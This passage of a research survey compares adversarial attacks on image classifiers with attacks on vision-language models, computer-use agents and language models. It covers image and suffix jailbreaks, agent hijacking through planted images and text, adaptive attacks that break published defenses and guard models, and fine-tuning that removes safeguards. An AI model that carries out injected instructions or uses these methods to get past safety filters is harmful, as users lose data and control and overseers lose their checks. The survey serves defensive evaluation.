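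SABER also does not fund work to make the blue teams' systems more robust, although the red team will share its findings with those teams. If the red team finds a way to stop the vehicle, someone else will have to pay for the repair and for a new attack to test the repair.

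## Whether the findings carry over to models that read images and text

Neither GARD's scenarios nor SABER's exercises include models that answer questions about a picture or operate a computer from screenshots. GARD did test "multimodal" systems, but these combined sensors, such as a camera and a depth sensor, and output a label or a set of bounding boxes. Today the term usually means a language model that also accepts images or sound and outputs text or an action.

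When two sensors observe the same street, data from one can in principle expose false data from the other, although the second sensor did not help in GARD's test with radar and optical images. A question such as "What is in this photo?" contains nothing that could expose an altered photo, so adding images to a language model mainly gives attackers another input to manipulate.

### Why the same attacks work

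In a typical vision-language model, an image encoder (often CLIP, which has public versions) turns the picture into lists of numbers. A small connecting network converts these into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model processes them together with the user's question. It then assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Each step is differentiable, so gradients can be computed from these probabilities back to the pixels.

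Suppose an attacker wants the model to answer a question q with a chosen sentence y, made up of M tokens. The attacker looks for the change δ to the image x that minimizes

−(1/M) · Σ log P(yⱼ | y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁, q, x + δ), with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε,

where P is the probability the model gives to the next token of the sentence and ε is the perturbation budget. If M is 1 and the possible tokens are class labels, this is an ordinary targeted attack on a classifier. PGD works on both.

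The first few tokens of the target are usually the hardest for the attacker to elicit. If the model assigns probabilities of 0.001, 0.6 and 0.9 to the tokens of a three-token target, the loss is (6.9 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3 = 2.5, and nearly all of it comes from the first token. Once a model has begun a harmful answer, it tends to continue without further help from the attacker.

Text is harder to optimize than images. An attacker can brighten a pixel by one level and check whether that helped, but cannot change a word by a similarly small amount. The gradient may point toward a useful change that does not correspond to any actual word.

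The limit on how much an attacker may change an image also matters less than it did for classifiers. Someone who uploads an image to get an answer the model was trained to refuse (a jailbreak) has no reason to make the image look normal. The change has to be inconspicuous only when the attacker places the image where someone else's model will read it.

### A test with known answers

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tried both routes on models trained to avoid harmful output. In the text experiments, the attacker could add 30 tokens to a user's message but could not alter the earlier conversation or the marker that starts the model's answer. An attack succeeded if the answer contained a chosen toxic phrase. ARCA, the stronger of two published attacks, succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-2, which had no safety training, but at most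 8% of the time on the safety-trained Vicuna. The other attack, GBDA, reached 1% on Vicuna.

To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak, the researchers built test cases that they knew had a solution because they had already found one by brute force. They took text from Wikipedia, put many different token sequences in front of it, and recorded which token GPT-2 produced next. They tried every possible sequence, or a random million when there were too many. After "Barack" the next token is almost always "Obama", but if "The first name [" comes before "Barack", the model is likely to close the bracket instead. They picked rare continuations like this one, with a probability of about one in a million, and tested whether each attack could find any sequence that produced them.

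ARCA solved 11% of the cases and GBDA 3%. When the researchers let the attacks change ten times as many tokens, the rates rose only to 31% and 10%.

A short calculation shows how little a failed attack of this quality proves. Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to be robust or vulnerable, and uses an attack that finds an existing weakness 11% of the time. If the attack fails, the probability that the model is robust rises to

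0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.89) ≈ 0.53.

An attack that found 99% of weaknesses would raise it to 0.99. ARCA's 11% detection rate was measured on one artificial task with GPT-2, not on Vicuna, but Carlini and colleagues expected aligned models to be even harder to attack. Running an attack first on a case with a known weakness would improve any test of a defense, including GARD's, because the tester would then have some idea of what it means if the attack later fails.

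The image attacks succeeded every time against two versions of Mini GPT-4 and two other open models, LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter. The researchers started from random noise, set no effective limit on how much the attack could alter the image, and then measured how much it had changed. LLaVA needed the smallest change. The researchers call it ten times more vulnerable than the others, but their averages show a gap of only about three to five times. Under attack, one model gave advice on getting away with murder that it had previously refused to give. The advice was poor, probably because the model was not very capable.

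Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better text attacks would also succeed. The language model receives images and words as numbers in the same form, so the image attacks proved that some combinations of numbers lead to harmful output. They did not prove that any text could do the same, because text can produce only certain combinations. GCG, a stronger text attack, confirmed the conjecture later in 2023.

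### When the model converts images into tokens

Some models convert each image into tokens from a fixed list, which prevents attackers from computing gradients directly from the output back to the pixels. Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) attacked one such open model, Chameleon, in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*. The conversion works like the rounding step in the truck example, and they got around it in a similar way to BPDA, by training a small network to imitate the conversion and computing gradients through that network.

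Their best images drew harmful answers to 71% of test requests, compared with 64% for GCG, and took about a third of the computation. But they measured these rates with the imitation network in place, and an attacker who can only upload an image cannot install it. With the original conversion step restored, the 71% fell to 47.5%, and another version of the attack fell from 70% to zero. The 47.5% is still far above the 2.5% without an attack, so the conversion step mostly masks the gradient.

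### From a wrong label to a wrong action

*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack that requires access only to the model's image encoder, which makes it grey-box in the terms used here. In one example, a model misread a military tank as an ambulance. *Attention Hijacking* (2026) uses full access to the model to search for a single altered image that forces the same response whatever the user asks.

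An attack can do more harm when the model controls a computer. *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) studied altered images that an attacker could place in a desktop wallpaper or a social media post, where an agent might capture them in a screenshot. The attacker controls only part of the screen, and the agent resizes the screenshot before the model processes it. Many agents also run a separate program that finds and numbers the buttons, and the attacker can't compute gradients through it. The attack has an effect only if the model outputs a valid command.

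In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how often an attack survives each of these stages. They used white-box access to five open models to build patches, then placed the patches on web pages that an agent visited during a harmless task. The attacker's goals included copying a private key and stopping a security service. They tested each model on 120 cases.

| Model running the agent | Wrote the attacker's command | Produced a usable action | Changed the computer as intended |
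|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100% | 25.0% | 0% |
| All five | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

The attack never achieved its goal against UI-TARS, although a test based only on the text would rank it as the most vulnerable. The attack may have failed partly because UI-TARS often clicked in the wrong place or repeated actions. Improving an agent's performance on ordinary tasks could also make it more likely to complete an attacker's task.

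The patches worked in 11 of 12 trials at the position Liu and colleagues had trained them for and in none of 96 trials at eight other positions. The failures at other positions are a limit of this attack, not a defense, since APRICOT's designers had already optimized patches to work from many positions.

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, did much the same for web pages. They attacked an agent choosing among similar items, such as products in a shop, by altering one product picture. They varied the picture's position and its neighbors while optimizing it. They also traced how the agent's code turns the model's answer into a click, and targeted only the tokens that affect the click. This reduced the number of targeted tokens from 88 to about 10 and raised the success rate from 70% to 92%. The best earlier attack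 succeeded 17% of the time when they measured success by the agent's clicks instead of the model's words.

The 92% success rate applies to page layouts that the researchers used during optimization. In shops, the rate fell by only 2 to 5 points on new layouts. Small thumbnails were harder to exploit, with success rates of 69% to 80% in listings for home services. The underlying models were mostly from 2023 and 2024, so the 92% figure may not hold for the newest ones, but *AgentHijack* shows that the Qwen3.5 models have the same kind of weakness.

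### Attacks on models whose weights are secret

Transfer attacks matter more for vision-language models than they did in GARD, because the strongest of these models are closed. Whether a transfer attack works depends heavily on the attacker's goal.

Image jailbreaks transfer poorly between models that read images and text. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues tested more than 40 open models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024). Their images always jailbroke the model they were made for but almost never any other. An image optimized against eight models at once worked on all eight but on none outside the group. Transfer became strong only when they attacked eight near-copies of the target, which an outsider is unlikely to have.

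In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation that the truck classifier can illustrate. The classifier's score is 3x₁ − 2x₂. A second classifier could store the two measurements internally in the opposite order and swap its weights to match. Both would give every input the same score, so changing the input from (0.5, 0.6) to (0.4, 0.7) would lower both scores to −0.2.

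The attacker could instead change the stored numbers, subtracting 0.1 from the first and adding 0.1 to the second. The first classifier again scores −0.2. For the second classifier, the stored numbers change from (0.6, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.6), and the score rises to −2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.6 = 0.8, so it more strongly classifies the image as a truck.

Gupta and colleagues argue that an image acts on a language model like a change to its internal representation, because each model learns its own way of converting images into that representation. They prove that if two models' representations differ by a random rotation, the effect that carries over shrinks as the representation gets larger. With 4,096 numbers, its average size is about 1% of the original effect. Real models are not random rotations of each other, which is consistent with attacks transferring between near-copies. Han and colleagues found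 the same pattern with agents. Their attack images succeeded 81% to 94% of the time on close relatives of the original model and 5% to 24% on other families.

Changing what a model reports seeing is much easier than jailbreaking it. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) altered a picture until several public image encoders represented it like a second picture, chosen by the attacker, and then sent the altered picture to closed models. No pixel value changed by more than 16 out of 255. Another AI model judged that the description matched the attacker's picture 60% of the time for GPT-6 Astra, 61% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Encoders trained on similar pictures probably learn similar representations, so an attack that works on some of them carries over to others. A jailbreak is harder to transfer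 because it has to exploit how one particular language model reacts.

These rates vary from run to run. On GPT-6 Luna, the same attack at the same budget succeeded 76% of the time in one test of 100 images and 58% in another. In a test of 1,000 images, it succeeded 53% of the time on Astra and 52% on Sol. Success also depends on the budget, and was only 13% on Astra at 4/255. At 16/255, people who were looking for altered images spotted 42% of them.

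Newer models are not reliably harder to fool. Zhao and colleagues fooled GPT-5 at least 96% of the time and the GPT-6 models much less often. But on Anthropic's models, their success rate rose from 67% on Claude 3.7 to 97% on Sonnet 5.5.

Some jailbreaks do work on closed models. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) reports that images built using the open model Qwen-VL had average success rates of 17% on GPT-4o, 30% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 35% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. All three models date from 2024, and the attack had a generous limit on how much it could change each pixel (32/255 of the full range).

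### Defenses, and whether anyone attacked them properly

As before, cleaning the image stops only some attacks and makes the model less accurate. In Han and colleagues' tests, JPEG compression lowered the attack's success rate from 92% to 75% and the agent's accuracy on ordinary tasks from 100% to 89%. Strong random noise lowered the success rate to 46% and accuracy to 59%. The researchers also replaced the predictable labels on page elements with random codes, which cut the attack's success rate on shopping tasks from 94% to 12% but left the agent only 16% accurate. They call this an "adaptive defense" because they designed it against their own attack. They did not then adapt the attack to the defense, so the 12% may underestimate how often an attacker who knows the defense would succeed.

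Zhao and colleagues tested DiffPure, the diffusion-based cleaning method, on older closed models. The attack on GPT-4o succeeded 72% of the time after light cleaning and 7% after heavy cleaning. Heavy cleaning nearly redraws the picture, so it may also remove details the user asked about. The attack was not designed to get past the cleaning step, so these figures may overstate how well DiffPure works.

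*Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) includes a test against an attacker who knows the defense. Its designers say the method resists attack because the attacker cannot be sure how much noise it will add and because an adaptive attack takes a lot of computation. Earlier defenses with either feature were still broken, so this one needs an outside test.

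Adversarial training, the most durable image defense, can be applied to the image encoder alone. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) does this with a perturbation budget of 4/255. When attacks were transferred between two models, it improved accuracy on questions about the attacked images by 1.0% and 0.6% over an earlier method. These gains are small, and defending against an attacker who has the model's weights would be harder.

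A defense can also check the model's answer. In *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested one such defense, which relies on image captions, against jailbreaks hidden in encoded text. It had almost no effect until they attached an unrelated picture, which cut the jailbreaks' success rate by up to 73 percentage points across tests on five leading models. When they aimed attacks at the check itself, the effect "degrades but holds". They present this as an observation about how the parts interact, not as a robust defense.

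The best white-box result comes from Circuit Breakers, which retrains a model to disrupt its own internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. Rando and colleagues optimized images directly against a version of Chameleon protected by Circuit Breakers, and the attack success rate fell from about 70% to between 0% and 4%, although the defense had been trained only on text. The protected model often produced gibberish, which they had to exclude from the count of successful attacks. They also kept their original loss, which rewards a compliant opening, while Circuit Breakers acts on the harmful content that follows. The obvious next test is an attack with a loss designed to defeat this defense.

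## Whether the findings carry over to language models

The Circuit Breakers defense stopped nearly all of Rando and colleagues' image attacks on Chameleon, but it failed against text attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, an attacking model that learned by trial and error got past it in 100% of test cases. Image defenses had likewise scored well until somebody designed an attack for them. But this attack did not use gradients, which had been the strongest tool against image classifiers, so the reasons for the failures may be different.

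### What changes when the input is text

Words cannot change in tiny steps as pixels can, so an attacker who relies on the gradient can misjudge how much a replacement token will help. Suppose a single number z represents each token and the attacker wants to minimize the loss (z − 0.3)². The current token is at z = 0, where the loss is 0.09 and the slope is −0.6. The attacker can replace it with a token at z = 0.2 or one at z = 1. Based on the slope, the loss should fall by 0.12 for the nearer token and by 0.6 for the farther one. In fact, the nearer token lowers the loss to 0.01 and the farther one raises it to 0.49. The attacker can use the gradient to pick candidates, but has to run the model on them to find out which ones help.

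Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the attack introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, runs the model on a random sample from the shortlist, and keeps the best. An attack on an image classifier can succeed with a single gradient. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) reports that a GCG attack takes 513,000 runs of a model, five or six orders of magnitude more than in vision.

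Text also has no natural perturbation budget, or cap on how much an attacker may change the input, because the only limit is how much text the model accepts. Jain and colleagues proposed limiting the attacker's computation instead. Zou and colleagues point out that one thing is simpler, since no rewording of a request for bomb instructions makes it right to supply them, whereas changing a word in a film review can change the correct label.

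Deciding whether an attack has succeeded is harder with language models. Zou and colleagues used two tests, one requiring an exact harmful sentence and the other a reasonable attempt to carry out a harmful request. On the open model Vicuna, their GCG attack passed the first test 88% of the time and the second 99%. Some researchers count any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, which would also count gibberish. Others use a second model as the judge. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) found that its judge agreed with people 98.65% of the time. But an attack can also fool the judge, so for *The Attacker Moves Second*, researchers checked the successful attacks by hand.

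The target may also be a system of several models, such as a filter that reads the request, the main model, and a guard model that reads the answer. The main model picks one token at a time, and gradients cannot pass through those choices, so an attacker cannot easily use them to work out how changing the request would change the guard's decision.

### From open models to closed ones

GCG adds a short string of tokens, called a suffix, to a harmful request. Zou and colleagues optimized one suffix for Vicuna and another for Llama 2, both open models, using 25 requests. On 100 new requests, the Vicuna suffix worked 98 times and the Llama 2 suffix 84 times. They then built suffixes using Vicuna and Guanaco, another open model, and tested them on closed models with 388 new requests.

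| Target | Request alone | With one suffix | With any of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The result for GPT-3.5 probably overstates how well such attacks transfer in general. Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's answers, so it is a rough copy of the target. Mahmood and colleagues had used the same method against image defenses, training substitutes on the defended system's answers. Zou and colleagues suggest that Claude 2 might look weaker against suffixes built on a similar copy of Claude.

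Still, these jailbreaks transferred far better than the image jailbreaks that Schaeffer and colleagues tested. The difference fits Gupta and colleagues' explanation that every model reads the same words but learns its own internal representation of an image. Ball and colleagues studied transfer in more detail by making 10,000 suffixes for each of four small open models. Suffixes transferred best when they pushed the model's internal state away from a direction associated with refusing. Similarity between two requests had little effect on transfer, so a developer cannot assume that a suffix built for one topic will fail on another. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

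DARPA helped pay for GCG, though not through GARD. Zou and colleagues acknowledge funding from DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory under agreement FA8750-15-2-0277. The "15" in such a number normally gives the fiscal year of the award, and DARPA did not announce GARD until 2019.

### Simple defenses and weak attacks

Jain and colleagues tried four simple defenses against GCG. One was a perplexity filter, which measures how improbable a text is:

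average surprise = −(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where n is the number of tokens and p is the probability a language model gives to each token after the ones before it. GCG's suffixes are mostly gibberish, so they score high. Suppose the tokens in ordinary text have a probability of 0.1, for a score of 2.3, and those in a suffix have a probability of 0.0001, for a score of 9.2. If an attacker hides 20 suffix tokens among 180 ordinary ones, the average is only 3.0. A filter that checks ten tokens at a time would still find a stretch that scores 9.2.

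The other defenses were paraphrasing the request with a second model, splitting its words into unusual tokens, and training the defended model on harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates on Vicuna, except for training, which the researchers tested on Alpaca.

| Defense | No defense | GCG, not adapted | Adaptive attack | Cost in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter, ten tokens at a time | 79% | 0% got through | At most 32% got through | Blocked 15% of normal requests |
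| Paraphrasing | 79% | 5% | Shown to be possible, no rate | Answer quality fell by about 10% |
| Splitting tokens | 79% | 52% | 11% | Quality score fell from 54 to 48 |
| Training on harmful requests | 96% | 95% | Not tested | Quality score fell by about 1 point |

The perplexity filter did surprisingly well against an attacker who knew about it. Jain and colleagues added perplexity to GCG's loss, but the optimizer could not satisfy both aims. Their best version succeeded 52% of the time without the filter, and 32% of its suffixes got past the filter. If the two were independent, only about 17% of attempts would do both. A combined loss like this would have been easy to optimize on images.

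Paraphrasing was less secure than its 5% attack success rate suggests. Jain and colleagues used the paraphrasing model's weights to find an input that made it repeat ten tokens of an attack exactly. They did not develop this into a full attack, and they thought doing so would be harder for an attacker without the weights. Against token splitting, the adaptive attack did worse than the original, so the original's 52% success rate is the more informative figure.

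The training result provides little evidence about adversarial training as image researchers use the term. Generating one attack could take hours, so the team instead trained on harmful requests that people had written. Madry's method works because it searches for new attacks throughout training.

Jain and colleagues offered two possible explanations for their results. Filtering and cleaning might work better for language than for images, or the text optimizers of 2023 might have been weak. They wrote that better optimizers would make language-model security "more like that of computer vision". They also argued that white-box robustness was too strict a standard and that developers should concentrate on grey-box attackers, since companies keep their models' weights secret.

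### Stronger attacks

*PRP* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on systems in which a guard model checks the main model's answers. The attack finds text that misleads the guard and gets the main model to include that text in its answer. In one test, Guanaco was the main model and a larger version of Vicuna was the guard.

| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, no guard | 12% |
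| GCG, no guard | 88% |
| GCG, guard in place | 14% |
| Adapted to the guard, using its weights | 83% |
| Adapted to the guard, using only its output scores | 91% |

These figures are enough to work out a DFOM, GARD's measure of how much lost accuracy a defense restores. If every answer that isn't harmful counts as correct, N is 0.88 and P is 0.12. When the attack ignores the guard, M is 0.86 and

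DFOM = (0.86 − 0.12) / (0.88 − 0.12) ≈ 0.97,

which would beat DARPA's final target of 0.95. Against the adapted attacks, the DFOM is 0.07 with the guard's weights and −0.04 without them. The guard may not deserve all the blame for the fall, because the adapted attack can also make the main model more willing to answer. Mangaokar and colleagues also counted any answer without a listed refusal phrase as harmful.

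They obtained similar results without access to the guard. They used GPT-3.5 as the guard and replaced GCG with a persuasion-based jailbreak. The guard reduced the jailbreak's success rate on Guanaco to 4%, but adding text optimized on open models raised it to 84%.

GARD probably paid for part of this research. Mangaokar and colleagues acknowledge DARPA support under agreement 885000. *Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning* (2023) lists the same number as a GARD award to Somesh Jha, who also worked on *PRP*. The program therefore probably reached language models in its last year, although its published scenarios did not include them. The work also seems to conflict with DARPA's 2019 rule against inventing new attacks, because Mangaokar and colleagues call their attack novel.

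*The Attacker Moves Second*, released in October 2025, reported the largest set of adaptive tests, covering 12 defenses. The researchers attacked each defense with the method they thought most likely to work: a gradient-based attack, an attacking model trained by trial and error, a search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts, or human attackers. Most of the defenses' designers had reported attack success rates near zero.

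| Defense | Approach | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimized safety instruction | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Disrupts harmful internal processing | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to separate instructions from data | Every case tested |
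| MetaSecAlign | Similar training, tested on agents | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detectors | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a hidden task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 95% |

The tasks differ, so the rates can't be used as a ranking, but the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is as wide as it was for images. MetaSecAlign let through 2% of a standard set of prompt injections and 96% of those written specifically to defeat it. Another team's paper, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), retested seven of the same defenses on a small open model and also found that good results on fixed attacks could disappear once the attacker adapted.

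In the MELON test, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how the defense worked and 95% when the attacker did. Even without that knowledge, the attacker could query the defended system and learn from its responses, which was usually enough to beat the defense.

More than 500 people also entered a public competition to write prompt injections. On a selected group of scenarios, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favors the people because it pools their attempts. Even with that advantage, though, a crowd attacking an image classifier by editing pixels by hand would be unlikely to beat PGD.

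### Did better optimizers settle the question?

Jain and colleagues were right to doubt text optimizers, because stronger attacks later appeared. The clearest evidence for attacks that use gradients comes from *Claudini*, in which AI agents developed attack algorithms. Their best algorithm got 80% of 40 harmful requests past an OpenAI safety filter with open weights, compared with 48% for the best existing method. Another, developed on three smaller, unrelated models, succeeded in all 50 test cases against the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, while the best earlier method succeeded in 82%. Most of the agents' progress came from combining and tuning known techniques.

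Most of the attacks that broke defenses in 2025 did not depend on gradients. *The Attacker Moves Second* calls gradient attacks on text "still unreliable" and recommends other methods. Mangaokar and colleagues' random search did about as well as their gradient attack, although it tried twice as many candidates at each step. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that gradients also gave limited benefit over random search in attacks on agents. The attacking model's capability mattered more, with a more capable model raising the success rate of one all-purpose injection from 10.7% to 45.2% on a small open model and from 0.4% to 4.7% on GPT-5.

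Language-model security therefore now has results similar to those in computer vision, but its methods differ. Many of the successful attacks are fluent sentences, so a perplexity filter, the strongest of Jain's defenses, would flag few of them. When a gradient-free attack beats a gradient attack on a language model, testers also can't conclude that the defense is masking gradients, which was a useful warning sign in computer vision.

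The dispute over access therefore matters less. A company that keeps its weights secret prevents attackers from running GCG on its model, but they can still send it suffixes built on open models, or use persuasion or trial and error. The resources an attack requires are a better argument for Jain and colleagues' focus on grey-box attackers, because a company can limit queries and ban accounts. *The Attacker Moves Second* takes the opposite view, that a defense isn't secure if anyone can beat it with a day on a cluster of processors. A tester can satisfy both sides by reporting attack success rates at several limits on queries and computation.

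### The newest models and defenses

In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested language models against adaptive attacks. By then the best models resisted nearly all standard injections, and fewer than 1% of the attacks collected from a large public competition succeeded against recent Gemini models. The researchers wanted to know whether prompt injection was solved.

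The test has 100 scenarios in which an agent does a job for a user, such as booking a tutoring session, and a tool returns text that the attacker controls. The attacker tries to make the agent take a harmless but unrelated action, such as recording the user's blood pressure. A program checks whether the agent took exactly that action, so no judge is needed. Sixteen attacking agents share notes and have 320 attempts between them. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt.

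| Defending model | 150 attempts by Gemini 3.8 Flash | 150 attempts by Gemini 4 Argon | 320 attempts by Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Argon resisted far more attacks than its predecessors, so models can become harder to attack. But a tester who used only the weaker attacker would have given Argon a perfect score, and even Argon's 66% may be too high. When Kurakin and colleagues had the attackers start with no known strategies and save each one that worked for later scenarios, the share of scenarios Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted fell from 34% to 5%. They do not report the same test on Argon.

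The study may make the models look weaker than they would be in use. A model might refuse an action because it is harmful, and Kurakin and colleagues deliberately excluded that kind of caution from the test. They also switched off Google's filters outside the model. In a separate test with those filters on, their attacks succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios, with 25 attempts at each. That test used a different model, attacker and set of scenarios, so the results don't show how much the filters helped.

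Papers on new defenses now usually mention adaptive attacks, but the attacks they test vary widely. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) tests two: adding well-known injection patterns to jailbreaks, and swapping in synonyms to avoid matches with a database. The defense did well, but both attacks are much weaker than the searches that broke the 12 earlier defenses. *RAISED* (2026) is more careful. Its adaptive attack never found a success to learn from, and the paper doesn't count this in the defense's favor. It claims robustness only against fixed attacks.

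In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closest to real adversarial training. They trained a guard model for web agents against an attacker that remembers what worked, reads the guard's reasoning and tries again, and they added each successful attack to the training data. They report that the guard also resists adaptive attacks on unfamiliar websites. This is the language counterpart of Madry's approach, which has the best record on images. But no outside team appears to have published an attack on WARD, and SAC's patch detector also passed its designers' adaptive tests after similar training.

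#### Controls outside the model

Some defenses use an ordinary program to check a model's responses instead of relying on a model to recognize attacks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defense configurations against an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets from models. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When a program checked each response before the user saw it, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. This method suits the task because the program can be given a list of secrets to look for, whereas no similar list exists of every harmful answer.

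The same idea can protect an agent's actions. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) combines two defenses. The first comes with a proof that untrusted text cannot authorize an action. None of 12 adaptive attempts to authorize one succeeded, though so few attempts would be weak evidence without the proof. The second defense has no proof and tries to stop injections from changing the model's answers. It stopped 94% of fixed injections and a somewhat smaller share of adaptive ones. The first defense's guarantee is strong but narrow, like those of certified image defenses, because an agent restricted to authorized actions can still give its user a false summary.

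It is less clear how well such controls work in larger systems. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a test for Progent and CaMeL, two systems that control an agent's actions from outside the model. The attacker knows the policy and may forge information about where data came from or persuade the user to approve a bad action. In June 2026 the paper described the outcome of a strong test of this kind as unknown, and said the field would be "repeating its mistake" if these defenses failed as earlier ones had.

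### Safeguards against retraining

Jain and colleagues saw little point in defending an open model against adversarial inputs, because anyone with the weights can remove its safety training by fine-tuning. Some developers therefore try to make the safeguards hard to remove.

Testing such a safeguard requires different limits on the attacker, such as the number of training steps or examples allowed. The test must also let the attacker adapt the training recipe. A safeguard may survive one recipe, but an attacker can keep changing the data, the learning rate or the method until something works, and the designer cannot fix the copy the attacker already has.

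Unlearning has done poorly in published tests so far. Che and colleagues quickly reversed it by retraining, and *The Attacker Moves Second* lists it among the fields in which researchers keep breaking published defenses. A durable safeguard may still be possible, but these results are a reason to distrust any safeguard that only its designers have tried to remove.

### GARD's findings, one by one

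The table compares language models with what GARD and the image research around it found.

| Finding for images and sensors | Language models | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that ignore the defense overrate it | Carries over | MetaSecAlign let through 2% of fixed attacks and 96% of adaptive ones |
| Attackers can fool a model and its detector together | Carries over | Success rates of 71% to over 90% against four detectors |
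| Cleaning the input harms ordinary use | Carries over | Paraphrasing lowered answer quality by about 10% |
| Attacks built on one model work on others | Carries over, unevenly | 87% on GPT-3.5 and 2% on Claude 2 |
| Proofs hold, but only within their scope | Carries over, for an agent's permissions | *Composable Trust for Language Models* |
| Gradients give the strongest attacks | Does not carry over | Random search did about as well, and people beat automated search |
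| A perturbation budget defines the test | Does not carry over | Testers count attempts or computation instead |
| Training against freshly made attacks lasts for years | Untested by outsiders | WARD dates from 2026 |
| Filters can remove poisoned training data | Untested in these studies | All of them attacked finished models |

The greatest gap is in the test DARPA intended as GARD's hardest, in which the attacker has the weights of the complete defended system. Researchers can run this test on open models such as Vicuna, but only the developer, or a tester it gives access to, can run it on the strongest closed models with all their filters on. Even Kurakin and colleagues, who work for the company that makes Gemini, used no gradients in their main experiment and left the outer filters off.

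## How governments test language models against adaptive attackers

Researchers outside the AI companies usually have to attack closed models without knowing how their filters work. Two government bodies get more help: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the United States, and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), set up in 2023. Both test models under voluntary agreements with developers and write new attacks for the system they are testing.

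### Standard attacks and tailored ones

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which CAISI first published in January 2025, measures how much tailoring an attack matters. Agent hijacking is prompt injection against a model that can act. The attacker hides instructions in an email, file or website, and the agent carries them out. CAISI used AgentDojo, an open framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office, a travel service, a Slack workspace and a bank. In each test, the agent comes across the attacker's text while doing an ordinary task for the user, and the attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task.

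The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the best models at resisting AgentDojo's standard attacks. The strongest of these succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and red-teamers from UK AISI then developed attacks for this model using a random subset of the office tasks, and tested them on office tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the agent's setting.

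The red-teamers apparently did not need the model's weights, since CAISI describes no access beyond running the agent. CAISI does not report how many hours they spent, however, so it is unclear whether reaching 81% took an afternoon or a month.

CAISI did measure what repetition adds. It took five of the attacker's tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom, and tried each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every task had a 57% chance on each try, 25 tries would succeed almost every time, so the agent must have resisted some attacks very consistently. But small chances add up. An attack that works on 5% of tries has a

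1 − 0.95²⁵ ≈ 72%

chance of working at least once in 25 independent tries, and one that works on 1% of tries has a 22% chance.

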